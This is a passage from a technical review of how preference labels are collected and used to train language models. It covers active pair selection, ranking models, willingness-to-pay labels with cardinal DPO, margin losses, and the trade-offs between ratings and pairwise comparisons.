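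The round-robin methods reached a correlation of about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain did better, reportedly with a ninth of the comparisons. Elo ratings did worse than Bradley-Terry with random pairs but better with Swiss pairs, which suggests that the pairing made the difference.

A second experiment ran from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 random repetitions. Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 on average before it ran out of informative pairs. If it really needs that many, it saves about half of a round-robin's comparisons, far less than the ninefold saving in the first experiment. Round-robin Borda counts still needed over 15,000 comparisons to beat it, and Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed over 17,500.

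When labels were plentiful, round-robin Borda counts did best, and Bradley-Terry needed 20,000 comparisons to match them. This is a little odd, because a Bradley-Terry model fit to a complete round-robin ranks items in the same order as their win totals. Borda counts probably did better because they covered every pair evenly, or because the Bradley-Terry baseline was fit for only 20 gradient steps.

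The experiment involved no people, reward model or policy. Each item appeared in about 50 comparisons under Swiss InfoGain, whereas a response in a preference dataset often appears in only one. A developer would need a reward model to apply what it learns from one prompt to others, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to collect data for such a model.

### Near-ties

The value $p(1-p)$ is highest for pairs that look evenly matched, which are the pairs people judge least consistently. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points. The result still led the researchers to train and test their reward model on only the 291 "much better" pairs, dropping more than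 half of the stated preferences. They had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people would probably be even less consistent on near-ties.

Near-ties can still be worth labeling when people judge them inconsistently, because the Bradley-Terry model accounts for inconsistency. By the arithmetic used earlier for two labelers, the retest figures imply that people chose the better response with probability $p \approx 0.85$ when their preference was strong and $p \approx 0.71$ when it was slight. The Fisher information is 0.13 for the strong preferences and 0.21 for the slight ones, so a label on a slight preference gives more information about the size of the gap. But it gives less information about which response is better, 0.13 bits compared with 0.38 for a strong preference.

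There is a second problem with seeking out pairs at $p = 0.5$. A model may predict 0.5 because it knows that two emails are equally good, or because it has no idea which is better. The Stanford slides separate the two cases by measuring how much the label should reduce the model's uncertainty about the reward $r$:

$$\text{information gain} = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r)\big]$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given the true scores, which comes from the person's own inconsistency. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to a gap of +3 and a gap of −3. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.28, so the label provides 0.72 bits of information. For a second pair, suppose the model assigns all its probability to a gap of 0. Both terms are then 1 bit, and the label provides no information. Despite its name,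 Swiss InfoGain omits the second term, so it selects pairs with unpredictable labels whether or not those labels are informative. It gives both of these pairs the maximum value of 0.25.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling near-ties for a different purpose, to get the order of every pair right. Their rule ranks pairs by the width of the model's margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. A pair with a gap of 3 ± 2 needs no more labels, because the whole range is above zero, but a pair with a gap of 0.2 ± 0.5 does, even though its range is narrower. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a tiny gap $\epsilon$. A rule that uses only the margin of error needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. Theirs needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$.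 With 100 pairs and a tiny gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This saves many labels if the order of every pair matters. But choosing the wrong response in a near-tie barely affects the user, and half of those 200 labels go to a single pair with a gap of 0.1. A developer who cared about the average quality of responses could stop labeling much earlier. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy.

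### Whether chosen pairs train better models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label, judging each rule by the models trained on its data. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote responses, a reward model estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two responses. A large language model then labeled the pair. The team used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

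| How the pair was chosen | Gain after DPO (mean of four benchmarks) | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model's response against a small model's, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, choosing uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random, while choosing pairs with a wide gap between the two responses worked far better. Using the two wide-gap rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed 60,000 random ones. Fisher information measures how precisely a label lets us estimate a score, whereas DPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, which helps most when the first is clearly better.

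The method in the last row complicates the case for careful labeling. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model always writes a better response than a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family, so it needs no preference labels. Yet it gave the best DPO result, mostly because of one benchmark. Much of the benefit of wide-gap pairs may therefore come from the contrast between good and bad text, and little from anyone's judgment. However, the same data produced a poor reward model, and the method did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

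*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting pairs did not reliably improve win rates over random pairs when the policy being trained wrote all the candidates. The selection rule picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in implied score. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, but the rule did prevent some training runs of one small model from collapsing. One policy's responses probably vary much less in quality than those of 30 different models, which would give a selection rule less variation to exploit. The study tested only one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and its labels also came from models.

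### Ranking several responses at once

A labeler can also put several responses in order. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ responses, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, which is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine. Four responses form six pairs, but labeling each pair would give less than six bits about a consistent order, because some labels follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

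Rankings can save reading time. Judging all six pairs of four emails separately takes twelve readings, because each email appears in three pairs. Ranking the four emails takes one reading of each, plus some looking back.

The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of a complete ranking as

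$$P(y_{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{(j)})}}$$

where $y_{(1)}$ is the top-ranked response. If three emails have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first is the top choice with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so this ranking has a probability of 0.49. Replacing $r$ with the policy's implied score gives a version of DPO for rankings.

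Under Plackett-Luce, any single pair from a ranking still follows Bradley-Terry, but the pairs are not independent. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) illustrates this with three equally good responses, A, B and C. A has a 1/3 chance of beating both B and C, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both comparisons involve A, so once A has beaten B, its chance of beating C rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

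A developer who splits rankings into pairs and treats them as separate labels overstates the amount of evidence. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled the pairs from their rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together in the same training step.

### Comparing groups of behaviors

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets people compare whole groups of video clips of a simulated robot. It clusters the clips by similarity and arranges the clusters in a ring-shaped chart. The user selects two groups, watches their clips side by side, moves any that seem out of place, and marks the better group. Lines on the chart show past comparisons and suggested new ones where three reward models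 disagree.

The program draws eight pairs, each with one clip from a group of five and one from a group of eight, which is enough for every clip to appear at least once. The team also tried using all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in poor behavior.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this groupwise interface and a pairwise one, for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise interface, and their error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise one. Policies trained on the groupwise preferences earned an average reward of 1,043, while those trained on the pairwise preferences earned 648, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the groupwise interface more efficient and useful but harder to use.

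The 86.7% figure counts the pairs that the program draws, so one judgment about two groups of five counts as five preferences. Tests with simulated users gave a better measure of how useful each preference is. With the number of preferences fixed, groups suggested by the program trained worse policies than ordinary pairs did. Groups that the simulated users picked themselves, by looking at the true rewards, did somewhat better than pairs, but not significantly so.

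People can take in several short clips of a robot at a glance, but they would have to read eight emails one by one. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 behaviors per round and doubt that their design would scale to language models.

### Repeated comparisons when people differ

A developer could also use extra labels to repeat a comparison with the same person. Gölz and colleagues showed that one comparison per person can fail to identify the response with the highest average value, even with unlimited people. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats would solve this problem when ranking a set of language models by average value across users and tasks. They assume that each user's choices follow Bradley-Terry with a known noise level.

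The number of repeats needed depends on $\Delta$, the smallest difference in average value between any two models. An obvious method is to estimate each user's gap from their repeated answers, limit the estimate to the possible range, and average over users. This can require on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats per user and task. For a user whose true gap is the largest possible, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and adding users doesn't remove that bias.

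Better methods need only on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do with fewer in the worst case. One of their methods uses the fact that a user's gap, apart from a known constant, equals

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $p$ is the user's chance of choosing the first model. The term $p^k$ is the chance that the first model wins $k$ times in a row, which repeated answers reveal directly. With $d$ repeats, the developer can estimate the first $d$ terms, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Making $\Delta$ ten times smaller multiplies the simple method's repeats by 100 but adds only a fixed number to this method's.

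A randomized version varies the number of comparisons each user makes. In simulations, it needed an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task, although a few users had to make many more.

The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two emails again a minute later will probably remember the previous answer and repeat it. Spacing the questions out, as in the three-day retest, would help but requires people to come back. LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per person.

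## Asking how much better: the willingness-to-pay experiment

However well a developer chooses the pairs, a plain comparison records only which response the labeler preferred. Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparing responses to the same prompt can't show how to trade off quality on one prompt against quality on another. They propose also asking labelers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 answers and used them to train a modified version of DPO.

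### Why money

The labeler puts the preferred response on top and enters the most she would be willing to pay to get it instead of the worse one. For the landlord emails, she might enter $3 to get reply A, which states the deadline, instead of reply B.

A five-point scale would also record the strength of a preference, but choosing between models means adding gains and losses across prompts, and an improvement rated 5 isn't necessarily worth five improvements rated 1. The scale also has a maximum, so a missing deadline and a dangerous medical error could both get the top rating. Dollar amounts can be added, since a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, and people are used to thinking in prices.

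Some labelers spend imaginary money more freely than others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, so that someone who types 10, 20 and 60 counts the same as someone who types 1, 2 and 6. This doesn't change which model is best for a single labeler, because it multiplies all of that labeler's scores by the same positive number. To combine labelers, though, the researchers have to assume that everyone saw pairs of similar importance, because the division would also shrink the prices of someone who happened to get more medical questions.

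### Squared error in place of the logistic loss

A reward model trained on prices minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)^2\big]$$

where $m$ is the normalized price of moving from $y_l$ to $y_w$. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Squared error is lowest when the gap equals the price.

Replacing the reward with DPO's implied score $s_\theta$ gives *cardinal DPO*, or CDPO, which needs no separate reward model:

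$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)^2\big]$$

Suppose the labeler's prices have a standard deviation of $1.50, so her $3 becomes $m = 2$. At the start of training, both emails have an implied score of 0, and the loss on this pair is $(0-2)^2 = 4$. When the gap between their scores reaches 1.5, the loss is 0.25. If the gap overshoots to 3, the loss rises to 1 and training narrows it again. With DPO, the loss at a gap of 3 would be 0.05, and training would keep widening the gap.

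Whitfill and Slocum use the same regression as REBEL, an earlier method by Zhaolin Gao and colleagues, but get the targets from people instead of a reward model.

### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, priced pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). They reported that naming a price made each label take 6–10% longer. The figure is anecdotal, but if it is right, a labeler who produces 100 plain labels in an hour would produce over 90 priced ones.

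The dataset combines two kinds of labels. Some are dollar amounts, and others are values relative to a reference improvement, which the labelers treated as worth 1. Only one labeler judged each training pair. On a separate set of pairs that multiple labelers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, somewhat less often than OpenAI's labelers did for InstructGPT.

Two examples from the dataset show how prices can capture how much better one response is than another. A full answer about data structures received a normalized price of 6.34 over a response consisting only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message that probably got there by accident. The more formal of two acceptable explanations of the nuclear family received a price of 0.13 over the other.

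Whitfill and Slocum offer two statistical checks, and I find neither convincing.

They observe that the prices have thinner tails than a logistic distribution and count this against the Bradley-Terry model. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise around the gap in each pair. It doesn't predict how the gaps vary across pairs, because that variation depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

The other check compares prediction errors on held-out pairs, measured as the squared difference between the implied score gap and the labeler's price. This error was 55.92% smaller after cardinal DPO than after ordinary DPO. However, cardinal DPO is trained to reduce exactly this error, and a model can do so without predicting which improvements labelers value most. Suppose the prices and ordinary DPO's gaps are uncorrelated, with the same mean and a variance of 1 each. DPO's average squared error would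 then be 2, while a model that predicted the average price for every pair would have an error of 1, a 50% reduction.

### Adding prices against counting wins

The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. The only trainable parameter was $\theta$, the weight, between 0 and 1, on Model 1 in a mixture of the two. The reference policy was an equal mixture.

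If each model has one fixed response per prompt, the implied score gap is the same on all three prompts:

$$g = \beta\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Cardinal DPO sets $g$ to the average of the three prices, counting a price as negative when the labeler preferred Model 2's response. DPO makes $g$ positive if Model 1 won most of the comparisons and negative if Model 2 did. If Model 1 has one win worth $5 and Model 2 has two wins worth $1 each, the average is +1, so cardinal DPO favors Model 1, while DPO favors Model 2. The experiment tests whether averaging the prices predicts a person's overall choice better than counting wins.

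Cardinal DPO favored the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, while DPO did so in 83.29%, a difference of about 7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, counting ties as right for both. This implies that 12 were ties, only cardinal DPO was right in 32, and only DPO was right in 4.

This is the best evidence that the prices are meaningful, although it involves very little training. Whitfill and Slocum also say that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

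### Training on simulated prices

In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on response pairs from UltraFeedback, and a reward model replaced the labelers. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between the two responses' rewards, while DPO used only which response had the higher reward. The same reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

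Cardinal DPO increased average reward over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many, although those step counts support a figure closer to a seventh. The advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences in reward. On pairs with small differences, the two methods ranked the responses about equally well.

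The simulated margins had no noise, which favors cardinal DPO in two ways. Its targets were exact, unlike prices from people who agree 67% of the time. DPO's labels also had none of the occasional mistakes that could have let a Bradley-Terry model infer the size of a gap. The result shows that cardinal DPO can use accurate margins, but it does not show that people can supply them.

### Training on real prices

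The third experiment repeated the training on CardinalPrefs itself.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response produced | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

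Whitfill and Slocum expected the unweighted results to be close, because prices help a model prioritize rather than get more prompts right. The weighted results fit that explanation. But a coin toss would score 50% on the first five measures, so neither model learned much about the labelers' preferences. The style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so a single pair could account for the difference if the subset was tiny, but the paper doesn't give the subset's size.

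Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of GPT-4. Cardinal DPO beat GPT-4 about 55% more often than DPO did, but both models lost more than nine times out of ten, and the paper gives no margin of error. On the knowledge and reasoning tests MMLU, AGIEval and TruthfulQA, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other.

The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO produced the preferred response 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both scored 34.0%, far worse than guessing. The researchers take it as a sign of robustness that cardinal DPO was never behind on the measures they repeated, but a half-point difference means little when changing $\beta$ moves cardinal DPO's score by 31 points.

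Another weakness of the experiments with full training is that Cardinal DPO differs from DPO in its loss function as well as its labels, so some of the gain may come from squared error itself. Whitfill and Slocum don't report a run with squared error and the same price on every pair, which would separate the two effects.

### What the guarantee assumes

Whitfill and Slocum prove that RLHF with a reward model trained on prices always selects the best available model if the data include accurate prices for every prompt and every pair of responses. No real dataset comes close to this, so in practice the outcome depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

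The proof covers the reward-model version. The argument for cardinal DPO relies on the conditions under which DPO is equivalent to RLHF, and the derivation of that equivalence lets the policy take any form. The case for using prices rests on the opposite assumption, that a model's limited capacity forces it to do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

The proof also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same however much the person has already spent. This is reasonable for small sums, but less so for a dangerous medical error, where the most a student would pay depends partly on how much money the student has. Dividing by each labeler's standard deviation corrects for overall differences in wealth, but not for a limit on the largest amounts they would pay.

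Whitfill and Slocum did not collect real payments, but they cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between hypothetical and real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which people bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each of several models. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism it used, a bidder buys at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than the bid. The best strategy is to bid what the subscription is worth to you, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain. The average of 8,460 bids was $2.96. The researchers couldn't deliver the subscriptions, however, and told participants so afterwards.

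Stated prices may also measure something other than importance. *LifeVal* (2026) compared what people said they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks to household spending, wages in related occupations and people's feelings during the activity. The match was only moderate, with an $R^2$ of about 0.4. This doesn't show that the stated prices were wrong, because the other measures are imperfect too. Household spending, for example, includes goods as well as services.

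### Sliders, margins and offsets

Researchers had asked people for the strength of their preferences before. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink and had them move a slider toward the better one. They modeled the slider's position as proportional to the difference in reward, with the slider reaching the end of the bar once the difference passes some fraction of the largest possible difference.

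If people answered perfectly, a slider position short of the end would give the robot an equation for the difference in reward between two options, not just which is better. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers significantly better than ten choices among "A", "B" and "about equal". But participants didn't rate the resulting robot behavior significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use.

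For language models, the usual approach has been to collect a few grades of preference and add a margin to the logistic loss, as Meta did for *Llama 2* (2023):

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Here $m$ might be 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses the same term in DPO. It sets $m$ to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' quality scores, so a difference of one point gives $m = 0$, which is ordinary DPO.

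These losses use preference strength very differently. The table shows how strongly a pair affects the score gap at the start of training, when the gap is 0. The scaled loss is ordinary logistic loss multiplied by $m$.

| Loss | $m = 0.2$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With margin or offset | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Scaled | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Squared error | 0.40 | 4.00 | 20.00 |

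With a margin, even the most important pair pulls at most twice as hard as an ordinary one at this point. Squared error makes the pull proportional to the price, as trading prompts against each other requires. But it also makes training vulnerable to mistakes. If a labeler types 1,000 instead of 10, that pair initially pulls 100 times as hard as it should.

Whitfill and Slocum write that Amini and colleagues took preference strength from a reward model trained on ordinal data, but they overlook the summarization experiment, in which Amini and colleagues used people's ratings on a seven-point scale. With GPT-4 as the judge and 100 test prompts, DPO with an offset beat standard DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five settings of sampling randomness. In a test on reducing toxic text, where a classifier provided the scores, the offset version cut toxicity almost in half with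 8,000 or 9,000 pairs. Standard DPO barely reduced it with that much data, but nearly caught up when given more.

Meta had a similar experience. The margin made Llama 2's reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, but it also pushed scores toward the extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

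### Later tests of stated strength

Nobody appears to have repeated the willingness-to-pay experiments, but several teams have tested strength labels that are cheaper to collect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison, which the cardinal DPO experiments lack. They trained reward models on the same 6,766 pairs with and without human strength labels, and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. Plain Bradley-Terry and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Labelers agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much until the team removed outlying answers.

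*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each labeler's own comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order, rather than treating strength as a number. It therefore doesn't matter if one person says "clearly better" more readily than another. Using labels of "slight" or "clear" to measure strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among four labelers instead raised it by 3.0 points. This result is in tension with Whitfill and Slocum's argument that how often people choose a response is a poor guide to how much it matters.

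It doesn't refute them, though. RewardBench counts every prompt equally, so a model gets no extra credit for getting the important ones right. A fair test would have people choose between whole models, as in their first experiment, but with real training and many more prompts.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, argue that hand-picked margins for each grade, such as 3, 2 and 1, are arbitrary. Their reward model instead learns the thresholds between grades from the data, so "slightly better" might cover score gaps from 0.3 to 0.9 and "better" the gaps from 0.9 to 2. On RewardBench, their best version had the highest average in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. It predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of test pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. However, the thresholds are the same for every prompt, so "much better" covers the same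 score gaps for a spelling correction as for a medical one.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let the amount of noise vary by prompt. They point out that plain choices can't separate noise from importance, because multiplying both the rewards and the noise on one prompt by ten leaves every choice probability the same. Their version of DPO combines strength margins with a learned noise scale and a correction for length. Judged by a reward model, it beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, but these results don't show how much the margins contributed, because they test all three changes together.

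Labelers could also show how strong a preference is without giving a number or a grade. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes showing people two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. The score gap in the weaker comparison then serves as the margin for the stronger one. If the comparisons came from different prompts, a labeler could say that correcting the medical answer matters more than adding the deadline to the email.

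## Judging one response at a time: ratings and thumbs up or down

The labels discussed so far all require at least two responses. A user chatting with a model usually sees only one, but can click thumbs up or thumbs down, and a paid labeler can rate a response 6 out of 7 without reading another. If such labels worked as well as comparisons, developers could have far more labels to train on, because people would give them during ordinary use.

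### A common zero

If both emails are useless, a labeler can show that by giving each a thumbs down, whereas a comparison still produces a winner. Wang and colleagues let their labelers answer "Neither response is valid", but left those judgments out of their data because the Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner.

A fixed standard can also help a developer weigh one prompt against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, Model 2 gives a dangerous answer to a medical question that Model 1 answers correctly, but Model 2 wins more comparisons because its answers to two other prompts are slightly better. A labeler who instead rated each answer thumbs up or down would probably reject the dangerous answer and accept all the others, giving Model 1 three thumbs up and Model 2 two.

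This works only because the important improvement crosses the line between bad and good. If the two small improvements also crossed it, Model 2 would win again. A five-point rating depends less on a single line, but the largest improvement it can record, from 1 to 5, counts only four times as much as an improvement from 4 to 5, whereas the medical correction in the example was worth 500 small improvements.

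A rating scale with a common zero requires all labelers to put the zero in the same place. Suppose a labeler's rating is the quality of the response plus a personal offset for leniency. The offset cancels when one person compares two responses, but it stays in the data when different people rate them, so a response rated by a lenient labeler looks better than it is.

### The same experts in both formats

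*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback directly by asking the same people for both ratings and pairwise comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five experts and 50 paintings for each of three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting). Each expert scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 pairs of paintings on the same five dimensions, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

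The experts agreed with each other more when they compared than when they rated. The rank correlation between one expert's ordering and the group's consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings, where 1 means identical orderings. Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement within a group from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

Much of the trouble with ratings came from how differently the experts used the scale. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, so at least one expert treated the five-point scale almost as a choice between good and bad. The experts differed this much even though they had studied reference paintings for each score level and could look at them again at any time.

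These rankings aren't an even test of the two formats, though, because each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons, but the expert rated it only once. A better-matched test converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. All five experts still agreed more often in the direct comparisons (42.4% of pairs) than in the converted ratings (28.7%).

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. In the time they spent on ratings, the experts could have compared only about 40 pairs each. One person needs at least 49 comparisons to link 50 paintings into a single ranking, so no expert could have ranked a whole category by comparisons in that time. So although the study shows that comparisons are more consistent, it doesn't show that they give a better ranking per hour.

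### Fusing ratings and comparisons

The experts compared paintings only within a category, so their comparisons can't show whether a typical landscape in the collection is better than a typical figure painting. The categories play the same role here as prompts do for a language model. Ratings allow rough comparisons across categories, which is the main reason Zhao, Lin and colleagues give for combining ratings with pairwise comparisons.

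Their method takes the order from comparisons and the scale from a few ratings that the experts agreed on. For each category and dimension, they chose up to two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, picking those whose scores varied least between experts. A program then computed Elo ratings from the comparisons. After each pass through the data, it pulled these anchor paintings part of the way back to the level the experts had given them. Finally, it converted each painting's Elo rating $q$ to the five-point scale:

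$$\text{score} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the anchors in all categories combined, so a 4 should mean the same for a landscape as for a figure painting.

The team repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both versions used the same comparisons and anchors, so any errors in those would affect both sets of scores.

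### Whether comparing is faster

A common argument for comparisons is that they are quicker to give. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed eight people judging how well captions described images. On average, a rating took 10.16 seconds, choosing the better match between two captioned images took 9.45, and choosing between two captions for one image took 9.52. The abstract describes comparisons as faster, but according to the results section, the difference was not significant.

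One slow participant accounts for most of the difference. Without that person, the three averages are 9.0, 8.9 and 9.1 seconds. Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison requires about twice as much reading, which may offset the time saved by an easier decision. They cite an earlier study of paintings by some of the same researchers, in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. Viewing a painting takes little time compared with scoring it. Most responses from a language model take longer to read than a caption, so the extra reading should matter more when people compare those responses.

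The caption study, which had only ten questions per task, also found higher agreement for comparisons. Two people agreed on 95% of comparisons between captioned images and 90% of comparisons between captions for one image. When the researchers converted ratings into choices and dropped the ties, agreement was 85%. It is fairer to compare this with the 90% figure, because the captions in those two tasks had similar gaps in their known ratings (about 1.4 points for the rated captions and 1.2 for the pairs for one image). The pairs behind the 95% figure were easier to judge, since their known ratings differed by 2.6 points on average.

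### Ratings and preferences in one dataset

Wang and colleagues asked whether ratings or pairwise comparisons train a better reward model for language. Their labelers saw a prompt with two responses, rated each on five attributes, including helpfulness, and then chose the better response and said how much better it was. Since labelers saw both responses while rating, these ratings are not really judgments of one response at a time.

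When labelers compared responses directly, they noticed many differences that their ratings had not captured. They consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Overall, though, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). Some of that correlation may come from labelers trying to be consistent with the scores they had just given.

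A reward model for ratings can use plain regression. If $q$ is the average rating for a response, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r_\phi(x,y) - q\big)^2\big]$$

This loss resembles the one for prices in the willingness-to-pay experiment, except that it fits the score of one response instead of the difference between two scores. The zero point therefore has a meaning. On the 0-to-4 scale the model learned, 0 means not helpful at all and 4 means perfectly helpful.

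The team trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The best rating model and the best preference model are effectively tied on RewardBench, where a score near 93% on the 2,985 test pairs has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference.

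To combine the formats, the researchers trained the finished helpfulness model further on preferences, using the scaled loss. Extrapolating the weight changes from this second stage raised the score further, to 94.1%. The combined model had learned from more labels than either model alone, so the gain doesn't prove that mixing formats is better than using the same number of labels in one format.

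The combination also lost the common zero point. The scaled loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the second stage doesn't keep them between 0 and 4. On RewardBench responses, the final model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer can use the final model to pick the best of ten responses to one prompt, but not to discard every response that is less than mostly helpful. The regression model can be used for both. The method used for the paintings avoids this problem because it keeps pulling the anchors back to their rated levels.

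### From prospect theory to thumbs up or down

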